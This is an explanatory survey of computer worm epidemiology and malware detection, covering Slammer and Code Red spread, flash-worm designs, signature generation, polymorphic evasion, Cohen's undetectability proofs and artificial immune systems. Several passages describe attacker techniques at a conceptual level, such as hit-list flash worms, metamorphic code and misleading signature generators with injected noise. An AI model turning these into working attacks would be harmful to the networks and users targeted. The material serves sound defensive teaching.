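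Filtering gives defenders extra time only if every copy of the worm looks the same. *Internet Quarantine* notes that if each copy looked different, defenders would need a new signature for every infected machine, and filtering would be no better than blocking addresses. A worm could evade filtering this way without any intelligence, by scrambling its own code as some viruses already did.

For Slammer, the deadlines would have been much shorter. Defenders would have had to block addresses within about 12 seconds. To hold the worm to 1 percent, or 750 machines, they would have needed a content filter running everywhere within 81 seconds. The real filters went up over the following hour.

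In the simulations so far, every machine on the Internet took part in the defense. For a more realistic test, the researchers took 338,652 of the machines that Code Red had actually infected, placed them in the 6,378 networks they belonged to, and worked out the routes between those networks. Then they let only some networks filter. The worm spread at Code Red's speed, and the reaction time was two hours. When three quarters of customer networks filtered at their own borders, the worm still infected more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines. When the 40 best-connected Internet providers filtered everything that passed through them, it infected fewer than 5 percent, because most traffic crosses those large networks.

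Against a worm ten times as fast, even the 100 best-connected providers could not keep infections below 18 percent, and reacting faster did not help. Those providers covered 99.7 percent of the paths between networks, but the worm spread over the rest. Blocking most paths lowers K but leaves the growth exponential, and a fast worm can still spread quickly when most of its probes are blocked. Moore, Shannon and colleagues concluded that a successful defense would have to react automatically within minutes and cover nearly all paths on the Internet, and they expected it to be very hard to build.

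### Slowing a worm down, and speeding it up

If defenders cannot react in time, they can try to reduce K before an outbreak starts. In 2002, Matthew Williamson of Hewlett-Packard Labs proposed that every machine limit how often it contacts machines it has not recently dealt with. Most people's computers rarely need to make many new contacts in a short time, but a scanning worm spreads by doing so. *Internet Quarantine* estimates that if every machine had this limit, it could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten without much inconvenience to users, though the worm would still grow exponentially.

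The factor should be larger for a faster worm. If each machine could contact only one new address per second, Slammer would have sent one probe per second instead of 4,000. By the formula for K, its doubling time would have gone from 8.5 seconds to 11 hours, which would have given people time to do a lot. But the worm may be able to switch off a limit that the infected machine itself enforces. A worm with fixed code could do so only if its author had expected the limit, and a limit in the network equipment would be harder to remove.

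Another defense, a program called LaBrea, answered probes to unused addresses and then kept the connection open, so that the attacking process had to wait. This could slow a worm like Code Red but would have been useless against Slammer, which sent its packets without waiting for replies.

Attackers can also raise K, or skip the slow part of the curve. In a population of 300,000 machines, the first 10,000 infections take almost three quarters of the time needed to infect half of them. Staniford and colleagues pointed out that a worm's author could avoid this wait by collecting a list of 10,000 to 50,000 likely targets before the release. Each copy would pass half of its remaining list to the next machine it infected, and the worm would get through the whole list in seconds. After that, the copies could work through all Internet addresses in one shared scrambled order. A copy that reached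 an infected machine would jump to a new random point, because another copy was already ahead of it on that stretch. In simulation, a worm that used both methods and sent 100 probes per second infected nearly all of 300,000 vulnerable machines in about 15 minutes.

Staniford and his colleagues estimated that a worm with a complete list of targets could infect almost every vulnerable server in under 30 seconds. He and three colleagues revisited this figure in *The Top Speed of Flash Worms* (2004). In the abstract, reprinted in the blog post *The math behind Flash Worms*, they call the earlier estimate far too slow. In their new simulation, a one-packet worm reached 95 percent of a million machines in 510 milliseconds.

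The attacker does all the planning for these designs before release, by scanning the Internet for months, drawing up the list and writing the rule for dividing it. Neither the attacker nor the defender has time to think during those 510 milliseconds. Mirai, which took over cameras and home routers in 2016, needed hours to spread, and the AI-driven worms that researchers have tested are slower still.

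Spreading slowly can help an attacker avoid detection. Staniford and colleagues also described a worm that would never scan for targets. It would wait on a web server until someone with a vulnerable browser visited, then infect the browser and spread to other servers that person visited. Because its traffic would look almost normal, the worm might spread for a month before anyone noticed, and reacting within a minute of detection would then be little help.

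### Where disease is a poor guide

The equations for worm spread come from epidemiology, but worms can lack a delay that health officials count on. Many diseases have an incubation period, so contact tracers can sometimes reach an infected person before they infect anyone else. A machine infected with the Slammer worm started attacking others immediately.

Distance did not slow Slammer either. In its first half hour it reached the United States, South Korea, China, Taiwan and Canada, among many other places, and no travel ban could have held it in one country. Some worms do spread more locally. Code Red II, an unrelated worm that exploited the same flaw as Code Red, made seven out of eight attacks on addresses numerically close to its own. Once it got past an organization's firewall, the closest equivalent to a national border for worms, it could quickly infect the machines inside.

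Worms differ most from pathogens in how well their hosts can be immunized. A patch works as soon as the machine is running it, protects completely against that exploit, and does not wear off. Few vaccines protect as well. The patch that would have protected Slammer's victims was available six months before the outbreak.

But patches protected unpatched machines less than vaccines often protect unvaccinated people. A disease dies out when enough people are immune that each patient infects, on average, fewer than one other person before recovering or dying. For measles, one of the most contagious diseases, immunity in about 95 percent of people is enough. A machine with Slammer that went on scanning for an hour before somebody stopped it could infect about 290 others at the early rate. To get that number below one, owners would have had to patch all but about 250 of the 75,000 vulnerable machines.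 If they had patched half, the worm would still have infected half of the rest in a little over four minutes.

A patch also protects only against the exploit it was written for. Nimda, a worm released in September 2001, had at least five ways to spread: a flaw in web servers, email, shared folders, infected web pages, and back doors left by Code Red II and another worm. Patching the web server closed only one of these. Nimda kept circulating for months, but no copy could infect a machine with all five closed.

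## How does antivirus software recognize malicious code, and where does it fail?

Antivirus software examines whatever reaches a machine, by any route, and tries to recognize malicious code before it does harm, whereas a patch closes one way in. For most of its history, antivirus software has relied mainly on signatures.

### From a captured sample to a signature

Suppose the technician who wipes the dentist's computer first saves a program that nobody at the office installed and sends it to an antivirus company. An analyst runs the program on an isolated machine, sees it attack neighboring computers, and takes the code apart. She looks for a signature, a run of bytes that every copy contains and harmless programs lack, and checks it against a large collection of ordinary files. If none of them match, the company sends the signature to its customers, whose scanners then block any file that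 contains it.

Scanning is quick. Computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis notes that a standard search method finds a pattern of M bytes in a program of N bytes in at most N + M steps. Often it needs only about N/M steps, because it can skip most of the program.

The analyst has to choose a pattern, or signature, that harmless files are unlikely to contain. A byte has 256 possible values, so n bytes of random data contain a given signature of L bytes about n/256^L times by chance. Spinellis mentions an 18-gigabyte disk full of music files, whose compressed contents look nearly random. A 4-byte signature would match there about four times with no virus present, while a 16-byte signature would practically never match. But programs aren't random data, and they share ready-made pieces of code. Even a long signature taken from such a piece could match thousands of harmless programs, so the analyst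 has to test it on real files.

Cohen illustrated the strength and weakness of signatures with a virus that wrote 1234567 at the start of each file it infected, to avoid infecting the file twice. A scanner could find every copy by looking for those digits. An attacker who knew this could release a version that wrote 123456 instead, and the scanner would miss it.

Signature matching works best against a program that never changes, because one signature detects every copy until the author releases a new version. But the author can buy the scanner and keep changing the code until it passes, so defenders usually miss each new version at first and detect it later.

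In *Automated Worm Fingerprinting*, Singh, Estan and colleagues (2004) estimated that extracting a signature by hand takes hours or even days, and the analyst can't start until somebody has noticed an infection and captured a copy. That delay was tolerable when viruses travelled on floppy disks, but it is far too long for a worm like Slammer.

Analysts also can't keep up with the number of samples. *Malware*, a statistics page from the testing institute AV-TEST, lists over 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs per day. This is only a rough guide, since AV-TEST was already giving the same number in July 2022. Kaspersky, which sells antivirus software, reported that its own products detected an average of 500,000 malicious files a day between November 2024 and October 2025, up 7 percent (press release, published in The Daily Star as *Half a million malicious files detected per day in 2025*).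 If an analyst spent one hour on each file, the company would need more than 60,000 analysts working eight-hour days. Most of the files are probably variants that software produced from existing malware, and few need a person's attention.

### Signatures without an analyst

Jeffrey Kephart and William Arnold built the earliest automatic system, which IBM used commercially, though someone still had to supply a captured virus. As Singh and colleagues describe it, the system let the virus infect decoy programs, compared the infected parts, and chose a string they shared that was unlikely to occur in normal software.

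Singh and colleagues' own system, Earlybird, needed no sample of a worm to produce a signature for it. It relied on the observations that some part of a worm's code is the same in every copy and that hardly anything besides a worm sends the same string from many machines to many others. Earlybird broke passing traffic into overlapping 40-byte strings and counted how often each appeared. Once a string had appeared three times, the system began counting how many different machines sent it and how many received it. When both of these counts reached 30, it reported the string as a worm signature, and a filter could then drop every packet that contained it.

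A higher threshold reduces false alarms but slows detection. With a threshold of two senders and two receivers, ten minutes of recorded traffic produced more than 1,000 suspicious strings, most of them probably harmless. A threshold of 30 left five or six, of which two came from live worms and the rest were harmless strings that the researchers could add to a list of exceptions. Detecting Slammer took up to five seconds with the higher threshold and less than one second with the lower.

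Earlybird ran for eight months on part of the University of California, San Diego network. It found signatures for several new worms hours or days before anyone published one. When the researchers checked it against more than 340 worm-related rules, they found no worm that it had missed. Its false alarms included mass advertising email and popular files on BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that, like a worm, spreads the same data from many machines to many others.

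The five-second figure applies to traffic in which Slammer was already common. At the start of an outbreak, Earlybird would have to wait for 30 different attackers to appear. At Slammer's early rate of growth, a sensor watching 65,536 addresses would have detected the thirtieth about 52 seconds after the release, when about 70 machines had the worm. To hold Slammer to 1 percent of its targets, defenders would then have had 29 seconds to get the filter running across the whole Internet. Earlybird came close to writing a signature in time, but distributing it that quickly remained far from solved.

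*Autograph* (Kim and Karp, 2004) took a similar approach but searched for common strings only in traffic from machines whose attempts to connect kept failing, as happens when a worm tries random addresses. This left less traffic to search, but Singh and colleagues point out that it missed worms that spread by email, and Slammer, which sent its packets without first opening a connection.

Neither system can find a common string in encrypted traffic. Singh and colleagues considered this problem fundamental in 2004, and most web traffic has since become encrypted. Much of the recognition of malicious code therefore has to happen on the receiving machine, after decryption.

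### Code that changes its appearance

Malware authors have several ways to hide the fixed pattern a scanner looks for. The simplest is packing, which means compressing a program and attaching a small routine that unpacks it in memory when it starts. The file on disk then shares few bytes with the original. Scanners can't block every packed file, because publishers of legitimate software pack their programs too.

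A *polymorphic* virus encrypts its main part with a different key in each copy. The short routine that decrypts it has to stay unencrypted, so the virus also rewrites that routine, using different instructions with the same effect. A *metamorphic* virus rewrites all of its code in this way. It might replace an instruction to add 2 with instructions to add 3 and subtract 1, reorder steps that don't depend on each other, or insert steps that do nothing. In 1987, Cohen described a virus that inserts such useless steps. A virus with 20 places where it can insert any one of ten useless steps can take 10²⁰ forms.

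Worms have less freedom to change than viruses because a worm has to get in through a particular flaw. *Polygraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2005) examined more than fifteen vulnerabilities and found that nearly all require some fixed bytes in any working attack. Some of these bytes make the receiving program run its faulty code, and others form the memory address from which the attacker wants the program to continue. For example, an attack on the flaw that Code Red used has to be a web request for a certain type of file, followed by one of a few memory addresses.

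Each of these fragments is too short to serve as a signature by itself. Newsome and colleagues found the address bytes of real worms in harmless web traffic too. But if three fragments each appear in one harmless message in a hundred, independently, only one in a million contains all three. Their system, Polygraph, therefore produced signatures made of several fragments. One kind required all the fragments to be present, another required them in a set order, and a third scored each fragment by how strongly it indicated a worm and added up the scores. To make the test hard, the researchers filled the changeable parts of their worms with random bytes, which disguised them better than any real tool did.

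Polygraph learned worm signatures from a pool of suspicious traffic and reportedly still worked when 80 percent of the pool was harmless. *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) showed that a worm could stop Polygraph from reliably producing useful signatures if about 50 percent of the pool was deliberately misleading traffic. A worm with fixed code could do this without understanding Polygraph, provided its author had studied the system before releasing the worm.

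Defenders can also write a signature for the flaw instead of the worm. For Slammer's flaw, Singh and colleagues suggest matching any message longer than 100 bytes to the port the worm used. Defenders can deploy this rule before anyone has written a worm, and a worm can't evade it by disguising its code, because the attack works only if the message is too long. But like a patch, the rule protects only against a flaw that defenders already know about.

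### Looking past appearance

An *emulator* is a simulated computer inside the scanner. The scanner runs a suspicious program there, lets it unpack or decrypt itself, and searches the simulated memory for a known signature. This defeats packing and most polymorphism, since the code has to restore its real instructions before it can run them. Emulation is slow, so the scanner can run each program only briefly, and a malware author can make the program wait until the scan ends. The program can also check for signs of simulation. A metamorphic virus never restores a fixed form, so analysts write small programs that look for the structure shared by a family of variants.

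Antivirus software can also monitor what a program does on the real machine and stop it if its behavior matches a rule. A rule might cover encrypting hundreds of documents within a minute, or sending out the same data the program has just received from the network. Behavior is harder to disguise than appearance, because a program that extorts money by encrypting files has to encrypt them. But the program may do some damage before it matches a rule, and harmless programs can behave similarly. Cohen pointed out that a compiler that compiles a new version of itself fits his definition of a virus. He also warned that an attacker who knew the threshold for an alarm could keep a virus just below it.

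Reputation systems use information from other machines. The scanner sends a file's fingerprint, a short number calculated from its contents, to the antivirus company's server, which looks up how many customers have the same file and how long it has been around. Polymorphism works against the attacker here, because a file found on only one computer is suspicious for that reason alone. However, a legitimate program that a small company has just released also looks suspicious, because it is new and few customers have it.

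A machine-learning program derives its own rules from millions of files labelled harmless or malicious, then uses them to score each new file. It can recognize variants that no analyst has seen, as long as they resemble earlier malware. Anomaly detection, which some researchers modeled on the immune system, instead looks for departures from a machine's normal activity.

Modern products combine several of these methods. AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test March 2026* (2026) covers 20 Windows products and 10,000 malicious files. The testers first scanned the files without an internet connection, then with one, and finally ran any file that a product had not yet detected.

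| Measure | Lowest product | Highest product |
|---|---|---|
| Detected by scanning, offline | 56.1% | 98.6% |
| Detected by scanning, online | 88.2% | 99.2% |
| Blocked by scanning or when run, online | 99.09% | 99.98% |
| Number of false alarms | 2 | 54 |

The best products let 2 of the 10,000 files change the system, and the worst let 91. Panda had the lowest offline detection rate and also the most false alarms, so an effort to avoid false alarms does not explain its misses.

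AV-Comparatives stopped collecting samples at the beginning of February and tested the products at the beginning of March, which gave the companies about four weeks to add signatures. That makes the test easier than a real outbreak, and the results don't show how a product would do on the first day of a new worm. AV-Comparatives also removed some older files that every product had detected, which makes the test harder than everyday use. Ten of the 20 products use just three detection engines, so a malware author who gets past one engine may get past three or four products.

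### Three proofs about perfect detection

Cohen's proof that no program can recognize every virus without error takes only a few lines. Suppose somebody has written a perfect detector, D. Given any program, D always stops and returns the right answer, "virus" or "not a virus". Anyone who has D can then write a program P that includes it and works as follows:

1. Run D on P.
2. If the answer is "virus", stop.
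3. If the answer is "not a virus", infect another program.

If D returns "virus", P stops without infecting anything, so P isn't a virus and D is wrong. If D returns "not a virus", P infects another program, so P is a virus and D is also wrong. A perfect detector therefore cannot exist. Alan Turing used the same kind of argument in 1936 to show that no program can always determine whether another program will stop.

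The proof doesn't depend on how D works, so it applies to machine-learning systems as well as signature lists. Improving D to handle P doesn't help, because somebody can build a new P around the improved D.

Cohen also showed that no program can always determine whether two variants of a virus do the same thing, because each variant can run that program on the pair and then act in a way that makes the answer wrong. Judging programs by their behavior does not avoid the problem. A compiler, for example, copies itself only when it receives certain input. To know whether a given run will spread a virus, the detector would have to judge the input by its appearance, which his earlier proof rules out.

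Cohen still believed that for any *particular* virus, somebody could write a detector that worked. *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (Chess and White, 2000) shows that this isn't always so if the detector may never make a mistake. The difference between the two results is in the order of the terms, where ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is":

Cohen: ∀ detector ∃ virus that it gets wrong

Chess and White: ∃ virus ∀ detectors get it wrong

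In Cohen's result, each detector may fail on a different virus. Chess and White describe a single virus on which every detector fails, even if the detector's author has a sample of the virus and understands it completely.

Chess and White's virus contains a replaceable part. When the virus runs, it applies this part to its own code and quits if the result is "true". Otherwise it makes a copy of itself with a random program in the replaceable part. Any program could turn up there, so for any detector written to find the virus, one possible form of the virus contains that detector. That form quits if the detector identifies it as the virus and spreads if it doesn't, so the detector is wrong in both cases. Chess and White also considered a more lenient standard, under which a detector may mistake a different virus for this one. The proof still works, because the form containing the detector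 is either this virus or a harmless program, never a different virus.

Spinellis asked how hard it is to recognize a known virus of limited length. He linked this problem to satisfiability, the problem of determining whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. N variables allow 2^N combinations, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every formula. Trying every combination for 60 variables would take 36 years at a billion combinations per second.

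His virus carries a formula, a counter that starts at zero, and a flag that starts as false. Each generation tries the combination that corresponds to the counter, changes the flag to true if the formula comes out true, and adds one to the counter in its copy. For the formula "(x₀ or x₁) and not x₀", it runs through four combinations:

| Counter | x₀ | x₁ | Formula | Flag in the next copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
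| 0 | false | false | false | false |
| 1 | true | false | false | false |
| 2 | false | true | true | true |
| 3 | true | true | false | true |

A program whose counter is 4 and whose flag is true is a descendant of the original virus only if some combination made the formula true. A detector that always identified descendants correctly and quickly would therefore also solve satisfiability quickly. Satisfiability is *NP-complete*, which means that a fast method for it would provide fast methods for a huge range of other problems that no one has been able to solve quickly. Spinellis concluded that reliable detection of such viruses is NP-complete too.

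### Why scanners work anyway

In these proofs, any wrong answer is a failure, even one about a program that nobody will ever have on a computer. Chess and White point out that no user would object if a scanner flagged P, since P contains everything it needs to spread and stops only because the scanner flagged it. They define acceptable detection as finding every form of a virus that can spread, while wrongly flagging almost none of the innocent programs that people actually have.

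Spinellis's virus is easy to catch by that standard. A scanner can report any program that contains the virus's copying routine, whatever the values of the counter and flag, and the scanning time grows only in proportion to the program's length. It will sometimes report a form that could never have descended from the original, but this does no harm because nobody needs such a program. A scanner can also treat a program as suspicious if it can't reach an answer in time, which the proofs don't allow.

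The proofs are enough to reject any claim that a product detects every possible virus and never makes a mistake. They also describe an idealized version of what malware authors do by hand. An author runs a scanner on new code, changes the code if the scanner flags it, and releases it when it passes. Antivirus companies can make this harder by keeping part of the detection on their own servers, where an author can't study it in private. AV-Comparatives gives this as one reason for cloud detection. A person still has to test and rewrite the code between versions, unless the code can generate a new attack for each target by itself.

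### One million files

A scanner can classify almost every file correctly, yet most of its alerts can still be false. Suppose a company has one million files, 100 of them malicious, and its scanner detects 99 percent of the malicious files and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. The scanner would flag 99 malicious files and about 1,000 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
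|---|---|---|---|
| **Malicious** | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| **Harmless** | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |

Of about 1,100 alerts, only 99 are real, or 9 percent. In general, if p is the share of files that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

When p is very small, the share of alerts that are real depends mostly on f. Raising the detection rate to 100 percent would add one real alert, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01 percent would remove about 900 false ones, and half of the remaining alerts would be real. The 2 to 54 false alarms in the AV-Comparatives test can't be used to calculate f, because the published results don't include the number of harmless files.

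False alarms limit how sensitive a scanner can be. If the company's staff have to check 1,100 alerts to find 99 infections, they may stop checking carefully. If the scanner deletes flagged files automatically, it will delete about 1,000 harmless files that somebody may need.

The calculation also treats all false alarms as equal, although wrongly flagging a file found on only one computer matters far less than wrongly flagging a file found on every computer.

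### When the update does the damage

On April 21, 2010, the antivirus company McAfee sent out a signature update that matched svchost.exe, a harmless file that Windows uses to run many of its basic services. On computers with a common version of Windows XP, the scanner treated the file as a virus and removed or quarantined it. The usual measure counts this as a single false alarm, but many of these machines, in hospitals, universities and companies, restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection. McAfee withdrew the update within hours, but a computer without a network connection couldn't download the correction, so technicians had to go from machine to machine.

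On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike caused a much larger failure through a bug rather than a false alarm. At 04:09 UTC it sent its customers' Windows machines a file of new rules for recognizing malicious behavior. One rule relied on a 21st item of data, but CrowdStrike's software supplied only 20, so the software tried to read memory it should not have accessed. It ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where such an error crashes the whole computer. Many machines crashed again each time they restarted, because the software loaded early in startup. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million machines, over a hundred times as many as Slammer infected. On many of them, somebody had to start the machine in a special mode and delete the file by hand.

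Each company's program ran on a vast number of machines, could change almost anything on them, and could receive new instructions on all of them at once. A worm's author would want the same capabilities. The companies needed to send updates this way because a new signature is of little use if it arrives after the worm.

After the failure, CrowdStrike began sending rule updates to a small group of machines first, and to the rest only if those machines kept working. A one-hour first stage would protect most customers from a faulty update, but it would also leave them without the new rule for an hour. A worm as fast as Slammer, which reached nearly all of its targets within ten minutes, could spread before most customers had the rule.

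## Did artificial immune systems protect computers?

Antivirus companies analyze each new threat and then send every customer the same rule, which is too slow to stop a fast worm. In the early 1990s two research groups looked for an alternative in the vertebrate immune system, which can fight germs the body has never encountered. An artificial immune system is a computer defense modeled on part of that system.

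A group at IBM wanted to automate the work of virus analysts. Its system reached customers and produced cures faster than people could. Stephanie Forrest's group at the University of New Mexico wanted each computer to learn its own normal state and react to anything else. Its systems detected real attacks in experiments, but few became products.

### IBM's decoys

Kephart's *A Biologically Inspired Immune System for Computers* (1994) starts from a count of about 2,000 viruses for DOS, the operating system most personal computers then used, with two or three new ones appearing each day. Kephart calculated that there would be 10 million by January 2000 if the growth continued, though he told readers to be very skeptical of this figure. In September 1999 IBM's laboratory had about 20,000. He also worried, correctly, that networks would spread viruses much faster than monthly updates could follow.

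Kephart thought it absurd to rely on a central laboratory, as if a health agency had to find and distribute a cure for every new cold. In his design each computer would defend itself:

1. Monitoring software looks for changed files and for behavior typical of viruses.
2. If it finds something suspicious, a scanner checks for known viruses.
3. If no known virus explains the change, the system runs, copies and opens a set of decoy programs, which exist only to become infected. Many viruses infect whatever program is in use.
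4. If a decoy changes, it almost certainly contains a sample of a new virus. The system compares the infected decoys and keeps the parts that are the same in all of them.
5. From those parts it chooses a signature, and it works out how to remove the virus from infected programs.
6. It sends both to neighboring computers in a "kill signal". A neighbor that finds the virus on itself passes the signal on, so the cure follows the path of the infection.

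The fifth step requires estimating how likely a string of 16 or 24 bytes is to appear in harmless software. Nearly every string that long is absent from any given collection of programs, so Kephart's system counted how often shorter pieces, of up to 5 or 8 bytes, appeared in half a gigabyte of clean programs. It then combined these frequencies into an estimate for the whole string. The estimates were poor as absolute numbers but ranked the candidates well, and Kephart judged the resulting signatures better than those human experts typically chose.

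IBM departed from biology by trying to repair infected programs instead of destroying them. The body can replace an infected cell that a killer T cell destroys, but a user's program may be irreplaceable. Repair was usually possible because most viruses left all of the original program's bytes somewhere in the infected file, since users would soon notice a virus that broke its host program. One IBM method stored less than 100 bytes of information about each clean program, including its length and a checksum, a kind of fingerprint. If the program later changed, the software tried cutting pieces out of the new file until the remainder had the old length and checksum. A match meant that something had inserted itself into the program, since an ordinary update does not leave the old version intact inside the new one. In laboratory tests, this method caught over 99 percent of infections by viruses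 that did not overwrite their hosts, but it worked only on programs whose information had been stored before they were infected.

Kephart also rejected attacking everything unfamiliar. A body's chemistry hardly changes during its lifetime, so its immune system can attack whatever is foreign and seldom do much harm. But computer users install new software all the time, and a false alarm may lead them to delete a program they need. In IBM's design, an unfamiliar file was a reason to investigate, and an infected decoy was the evidence of a virus.

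By 1994 IBM was using most of these parts in its own laboratory. Over three years the decoys had captured samples of more than 2,000 viruses. One expert working half-time kept up with new arrivals, while some competitors employed a dozen or more analysts. The decoys worked because the viruses could not recognize them. David Chess of IBM said in *IBM, Symantec Team Automates Anti-Virus Efforts* (Enterprise Systems Journal, 1999) that some viruses spread only on alternate Wednesdays or under one version of DOS. The laboratory could find many such conditions by rerunning the test with a different date or operating system, and it passed the remaining cases to a person. Repeated testing works against a condition that an author has written into the code, because the condition stays the same from one test to the next.

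### The central laboratory returns

Steve White and colleagues at IBM described the commercial version in 1999. Bussa's *The Future of Fighting Viruses* traces a suspicious file through it. The antivirus program on a customer's computer sends the file to the company's administrator, who can remove confidential material or stop the file from leaving. The file then goes over an encrypted connection to a gateway and from there to a central analysis laboratory. Machines there infect decoys, derive a signature and test it. The cure returns by the same route, and the administrator can install it on every computer in the company. A person takes over if any step fails.

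IBM dropped the kill signal and returned to the central laboratory that Kephart had thought absurd, partly because the analysis needed a lot of computing power and a collection of infected files that IBM did not want on customers' machines. Kephart had also foreseen that computers might pass on mistaken or forged kill signals, and a central laboratory could check a cure before anyone received it.

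A central laboratory can be overwhelmed, however. During an outbreak the number of samples rose by up to a thousand times, according to MIT Technology Review's *Automated Virus Busters* (2000). To handle this, the gateways compared each new sample with files the laboratory had already analyzed and returned the existing cure if there was one. Chess said the gateways had been harder to build than people would expect. Harmless files also caused trouble, because the system could spend a long time trying to make a virus appear where there was none. After a rumor that files named EXPLORER.EXE were infected, IBM received thousands of copies of Windows Explorer, an ordinary part of Windows.

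The reported turnaround times measure different things. In 1997 the prototype took less than two minutes to derive a cure for most viruses that infected programs and about five for macro viruses, which live in documents, not counting the time to send the sample and deliver the cure. MIT Technology Review reported that human analysts at the antivirus company Symantec took six hours to produce a cure for the Melissa virus in March 1999, and that IBM's system could do it in 40 minutes. Symantec claimed in a sales document for the new system that its people had "resolved" Melissa in less than an hour. The two accounts may count from different starting points, and Symantec had an interest in the shorter one. CFO magazine gave a typical time of less than an hour for a new virus, and quoted a Meta Group analyst who doubted that a 24-hour turnaround was enough for viruses that mailed themselves to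 everyone in an address book.

A cure produced in 40 minutes would have been ready within the two hours that defenders would have had to start filtering a worm as fast as Code Red, but it would then have had to reach nearly every network in the remaining 80 minutes. White told the Los Angeles Times (*Computer World Battles Faster-Moving Viruses*) that the only workable answer to worms was a fully automatic response. He was right about the speed required, but his own system had been built around viruses in files. Its decoy files would not have captured Code Red or Slammer, which ran only in memory and infected no files.

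Symantec licensed the technology in May 1999 and announced the first commercial product that used it, a version of Norton AntiVirus, in October 2000. The name "Digital Immune System" later disappeared, but automatic analysis became routine throughout the industry. The published figures show that the laboratory worked quickly, but not how many infections this prevented.

### Negative selection

Kephart had rejected the idea that a computer could recognize intruders simply because they were foreign, but Forrest's group took it up. The immune system makes T cells with receptors of random shapes. In the thymus, an organ in the chest, it destroys those that bind to the body's own proteins, so the survivors can react only to something else. In *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer* (1994), Forrest, Perelson and colleagues turned this process into an algorithm called negative selection.

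Suppose a file consists of the strings 0010, 1000, 1001, 0000, 0100 and 0011, which together make up "self". The algorithm generates random strings and compares each with the file. If it generates 0111, 1000, 0101 and 1001, it discards 1000 and 1001, because they are in the file, and keeps 0111 and 0101 as detectors. From then on it regularly compares the detectors with the file. If a virus changes 0011 to 0111, a detector matches and the algorithm reports a change without needing any information about the virus.

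Real strings are longer, so an exact match between a detector and a changed string would almost never happen. The algorithm therefore counts two strings as matching if they agree in at least r neighboring positions. With r = 8, two random 32-bit strings match with a probability of about 0.05. A smaller r lets each detector recognize more changes, but the algorithm also has to discard more random candidates because they match the file.

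This waste determines the cost. Let Pm be the probability that two random strings match, Ns the number of strings in the protected file, and Pf the acceptable probability of missing a random change to one string. A single detector misses the change with probability 1 − Pm, so about −ln(Pf)/Pm detectors are needed to bring the probability of a miss down to Pf. A random candidate survives comparison with the whole file with probability (1 − Pm)^Ns. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the number of candidates that the algorithm has to generate:

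candidates = −ln(Pf) / (Pm (1 − Pm)^Ns)

If Pm = 0.02 and Pf = 0.1, the algorithm needs 115 detectors to catch nine changes in ten, whatever the size of the file. For a file of 100 strings, about 13 percent of candidates survive, so the algorithm has to generate about 870. For 500 strings, only about one candidate in 24,000 survives, so it has to generate about 2.8 million. Forrest and her colleagues showed that the number of candidates is smallest when Pm is about 1/Ns, so the matching rule should be stricter for larger files.

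| Strings in the file | Candidates if Pm = 0.02 | Candidates if Pm = 1/Ns | Detectors kept if Pm = 1/Ns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 870 | 630 | 230 |
| 500 | 2.8 million | 3,100 | 1,150 |
| 1,000 | 68 billion | 6,300 | 2,300 |

The stricter rule avoids the need for a very large number of candidates, but the number of detectors then grows with the size of the file. A thousand 32-bit strings are also only 4 kilobytes, much less than most programs.

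Real programs were easier to protect than the formula suggests. The researchers infected a DOS program of 655 strings with a simple virus called Timid, which changed the first five bytes and added 300 at the end. Ten detectors caught the infection in all 100 trials. Generating them took about 7,300 candidates, compared with the roughly 100 million the formula predicts. Programs contain much more repetition than random data, so they rule out fewer candidates. The virus also changed dozens of strings at once, while the formula is based on only one changing. Very small changes were harder to detect. In another test, 100 detectors caught a change to a single machine instruction only 76 percent of the time.

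An ordinary cryptographic checksum would catch practically any change to a file, with much less computation. Forrest and colleagues acknowledged that other tools already detected changes, but saw an advantage in giving every computer different detectors. If each of five computers misses a given change one time in ten, and the misses are independent, all five will miss it one time in 100,000. An attacker who finds a gap in one computer's detectors can't count on finding the same gap elsewhere. A worm has to get past the detectors on many computers, so even unreliable ones could expose it early if the computer that catches it warns the others.

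### Gaps that no detector can fill

Some foreign strings, called holes, are undetectable under a given matching rule. Suppose the file contains 110 and 011, and strings match if they agree in two neighboring positions. A detector for 111 would have to begin with 11, and so also match 110, or end with 11, and so also match 011. The algorithm discards either kind of detector, so it can never detect 111, however many candidates it generates.

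Forrest and colleagues recognized a related weakness, which was that a virus assembled entirely from pieces of the protected program would escape detection. They thought such a virus would be very hard to write, and suggested cutting the file into strings of a different length on each computer, so that few pieces would be usable on every computer. The immune system has a similar safeguard, because different people's cells present different fragments of the same protein to T cells.

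Network traffic changes constantly, whereas files are fairly stable. Steven Hofmeyr and Forrest tried negative selection on traffic with a system called LISYS, which *Immunity by Design* describes as distributed across the computers it protects, with no central controller. LISYS recorded which computer opened each new connection, which computer received it, and which service they used, and compressed these three facts into a 49-bit string.

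Each computer generated its own random detectors. For the first few days, LISYS deleted any detector that matched a connection, on the assumption that traffic in that period was harmless. A surviving detector raised an alarm only after several matches. If a person confirmed the alarm, the detector became a memory detector, which needed fewer matches to raise another alarm. If nobody confirmed it, LISYS deleted the detector. LISYS also replaced some other detectors at random, which let it adapt to gradual changes in normal traffic.

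Hofmeyr and Forrest reported that LISYS, tested on a network of 50 computers in their department, detected all seven intrusions with about two false alarms a day, a manageable number for one department. But LISYS examined very little of the traffic. It didn't check the contents, so an exploit sent between two computers over a service they normally used with each other would have looked harmless. It also monitored only attempts to open a connection, so it would have missed Slammer, which spread without opening one.

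Jungwon Kim and Peter Bentley of University College London had proposed a similar design. *An Artificial Immune Model for Network Intrusion Detection* compares the design's properties with what a network defense requires. In 2001 they tested negative selection on a much fuller description of network traffic and found that generating enough detectors would take impractically long. A fuller description produces longer strings and many more distinct examples of normal traffic, and the number of examples is the exponent in the formula. They concluded that negative selection was useful for weeding out bad detectors produced by another method, but could not produce a whole set by itself.

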